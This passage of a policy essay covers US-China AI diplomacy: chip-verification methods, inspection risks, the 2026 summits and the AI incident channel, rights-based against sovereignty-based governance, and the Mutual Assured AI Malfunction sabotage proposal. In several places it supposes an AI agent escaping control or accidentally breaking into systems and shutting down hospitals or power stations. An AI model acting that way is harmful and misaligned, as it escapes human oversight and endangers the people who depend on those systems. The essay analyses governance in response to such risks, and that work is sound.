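| Large training runs | Developers' records and tests on a sample of chips | Training on chips that nobody has declared |
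| Methods and finished models | Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost everything |

A trusted server can help to verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. This could show that a chip sold to Malaysia had not moved to Moscow, but not which building it was in.

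Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because a data centre that trains a new model looks much like one that answers customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would check whether the fingerprints from a random sample of chips matched the record. They could also repeat short stretches of training to check that the record was genuine.

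The sample could be fairly small. If a developer used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, and each of those chips held evidence of it, inspectors who tested *n* chips would have a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of finding at least one. Testing 300 chips would give them a 95% chance, however many the developer owned. But this method covers only declared chips, and nobody has shown that the fingerprints would remain reliable if a government tried to fake them.

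Some AI activities leave almost nothing to inspect. A researcher can remember a new training method, and a thief can carry a finished model on a portable drive. Small training runs that adapt an existing model for hacking need few chips. Promises about weapons are among the hardest to check, because an army could use a software update to let a drone make decisions without a human.

### The risks of letting inspectors in

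Inspectors who can see enough to catch a cheat may also see things they could steal or misuse. A model's weights are worth billions of dollars, and an enemy could use a list of data centres to choose what to bomb. The computers that hold the model may also hold customers' emails and medical records.

Governments have rejected inspections for such reasons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, saying that it would not catch cheats but would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chips that might let someone track them or switch them off. Nvidia denied this, but a chip that reports its location to a foreign inspector would openly allow the tracking that Beijing feared.

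As with the partial X-rays at Votkinsk, inspectors could have limited access. They could see fingerprints of the weights instead of the weights themselves, and repeat parts of the training on an isolated computer that both governments had examined. Inspections could exclude customers' data, such as their questions to the model, because inspectors would only need to see how it was trained. This would protect secrets better than open access, but both governments would have to trust the equipment.

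### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Washington and Beijing have not come close to negotiating inspections. According to the Los Angeles Times, they held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco, and Xi Jinping seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel. The two governments sent delegations to Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

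Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. Daniel Remler, who took part in the talks for the State Department, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI as it claims. He notes that leaders of its top laboratories have said openly that they lack the computing power to keep up. Both explanations could be true, since a government can take a danger seriously and still suspect its rival of exploiting it.

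In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the White House's published wording was narrower and would allow AI to interpret the radar signals that could lead a president to launch.

Trump's administration showed little interest in the dialogue until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. Before Trump visited Beijing in May, American officials explored reviving the idea of an emergency channel. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication about AI risks among the combined results of that summit and the next. The specific channel dates from September.

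Chinese and American negotiators discussed AI again during trade talks just before Xi's visit to Washington that month (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). After the summit, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails. Xi said AI must develop under human control (ChinaTechNews.com, *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026).

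The announcement did not define an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report such events, then a shared threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, suggested limiting the channel to serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

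On 10 November Bessent set out plans for the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

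Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments gave overlapping but different accounts. In a CNBC interview, Bessent reported a promise to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" made with AI. He also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", a much looser rule (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A drone that chose one soldier as its target on its own would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Bessent added that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

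In the Chinese account, which Global Times took from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. That account does not mention a military agreement. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed guardrails were good. The accounts are compatible, but only the American one describes a specific promise.

None of this is legally binding. The statement on nuclear weapons is a political commitment, the September agreement creates ways to talk, and the military promise rests on what Bessent says the leaders told each other. A hotline can still prevent a war without a treaty. If an American agent accidentally shut down a power station in Shanghai, an early call could stop Beijing from treating it as an attack, if Beijing believed the caller.

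### Putin and the G20

Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. The four points of their joint declaration cover UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war, and do not mention AI (Gândul's *Summitul istoric SUA–Rusia–China s-a încheiat cu o declarație comună în patru puncte* (2026)). But Putin told reporters that the three had discussed the opportunities and threats of AI, according to the Russian parliament's newspaper, *Parlamentskaya Gazeta*. He gave no details of any agreement on AI.

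Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, and Putin acknowledged that their declaration was not binding (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). The China specialist Bonnie Glaser suggests in the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral* (2026) that the talks could cover crisis communication and the dangers of new technologies. The dialogue would be a sensible place to discuss AI in nuclear warning systems, an issue that involves Russia because of its nuclear arsenal rather than its language models.

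As of early December, Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump had said that Xi would attend, and Russia was sending its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov (АиФ's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)). Discussion of tariffs and the trade truce, which was set to expire on 10 January, would leave the leaders less time for AI.

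### Surveillance and speech

Both governments lose if an AI agent shuts down a hospital, so both gain from a warning. They have no common interest in what a chatbot may say about the Tiananmen Square massacre. An American user wants an honest answer, but Chinese regulators would treat one as a failure of the model. Any agreement on "AI safety" therefore needs a narrow definition of harm. Chan's limit to physical and economic damage would exclude political speech, whereas a promise to prevent "social instability" would let a government report a dissident's chatbot as a safety incident.

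The UN Convention against Cybercrime shows how a broader agreement can help governments punish dissent. Russia proposed the treaty, the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and more than 60 states signed it the following October. It helps governments obtain electronic evidence from one another, not only about hacking but about any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Spreading false information about the armed forces easily qualifies under Russian law. A government can refuse a request that it thinks is meant to punish someone for political opinions, but a government that shares Moscow's view of dissent has no reason to do so.

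Two sets of proposals for governing AI show the same conflict. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. China's main proposals are the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and an action plan of July 2025. China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that July.

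| | Council of Europe convention | China's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on states that ratify it | None |
| Starting point | A person's rights | A state's sovereignty and its right to develop AI |
| Complaints | States must provide remedies for violations of human rights | No procedure for individuals |
| Speech | Protects democratic debate | Opposes using AI to sway opinion or interfere in other states' affairs |
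| Poorer countries | Little practical help | Promises training, technology and a larger voice |

The convention is weaker than its supporters might wish. States do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. They also have some choice in how they deal with private companies. An American signature does not bind the United States without ratification, which is unlikely under a president who opposes "globalist regulation".

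China's proposals also call for privacy, safety and human control, so the two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. But sovereignty protects a government from foreign interference without protecting citizens from that government. A Kenyan official may welcome a promise of computing power without lectures, but that promise does nothing for a Kenyan journalist whose phone the police have searched. The European convention would at least require a remedy for her if Kenya joined and did not treat the search as a matter of national security.

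A single agreement covering both accidents and surveillance would probably fail, or be worded so vaguely that each side could interpret it as it liked. The United States and China would do better to negotiate over accidents and weapons, while democracies make rules about surveillance among themselves.

### Whether safety deals sideline human rights

Keeping the subjects separate has a drawback, because a president who needs Xi's help with AI may stop mentioning Xinjiang, and officials may postpone sanctions on a surveillance company to avoid upsetting the talks. Agreement among great powers can also harm people who are not represented in the negotiations.

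The third point of the Shenzhen declaration, for example, stresses the immunity of state officials and warns the International Criminal Court, which has issued a warrant for Putin over alleged war crimes in Ukraine, not to abuse its powers. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, told Reuters in a report published by The Korea Times that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer". The declaration does not mention Ukraine. The leaders weakened an institution that protects human rights and got no AI agreement in return.

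The Cold War shows that governments can negotiate about weapons and press each other on rights at the same time. In 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act, in which 35 states accepted Europe's borders and promised to respect human rights. The act was not legally binding, and Soviet authorities jailed many of the people who tried to hold them to it. But dissidents in Moscow and Prague could now cite a text that their own governments had signed.

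Arms control did not require Reagan to keep quiet about Soviet emigration policy. While negotiating over missiles, he also raised the cases of Soviet Jews who wanted to emigrate. Fewer than 1,000 left in 1986 and about 71,000 in 1989, mostly because of Gorbachev's reforms rather than the negotiations.

Making every safety measure depend on progress on human rights would be worse. If the United States refused to warn China about an escaped AI agent until Beijing closed its camps in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs would be no freer and everyone would be in more danger. The human rights objection is much stronger against a deal that gives Beijing something it can use for repression, such as surveillance software or a list of Chinese users of American chatbots. Governments can refuse such deals and still share safety warnings.

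### Threatening sabotage instead

Governments could also restrain a rival without any agreement by threatening sabotage, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already roughly describes the situation among the great powers because large AI projects are easy to attack.

An insider or hacker might secretly sabotage a training run, for example, before anyone considered attacking a data centre. The paper recommends that governments say in advance what they would do, and that they build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

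The plan needs little trust, but it still needs a clear rule for when an AI project has gone too far and a way to check whether one has. Under nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, but under this plan it would strike first because of what an AI system might soon be able to do. AI improves gradually, so two intelligence agencies could look at the same data centre and disagree about whether it had broken the rule. RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025).

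Sabotage may also fail to stop the project. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear programme. An AI developer can keep copies of its model in several places, so destroying one building might delay the developer by only a few months.

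Secret sabotage may also fail to deter anyone, because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons and a developer might never realise that a rival had spoiled one. The developer might equally blame a rival for its own mistake. Tampering with an advanced model could also make it behave less predictably, which is the danger the threat of sabotage is supposed to prevent.

If both governments were ready to attack each other's data centres, they would need an incident channel even more, because an agent that escaped by accident could look like the start of a sabotage campaign. Inspections would also reduce the risk of striking a project that was nowhere near superintelligence. But what each side learned from inspections would make the other's data centres easier to destroy, so governments that relied on sabotage would have a new reason to keep inspectors out.
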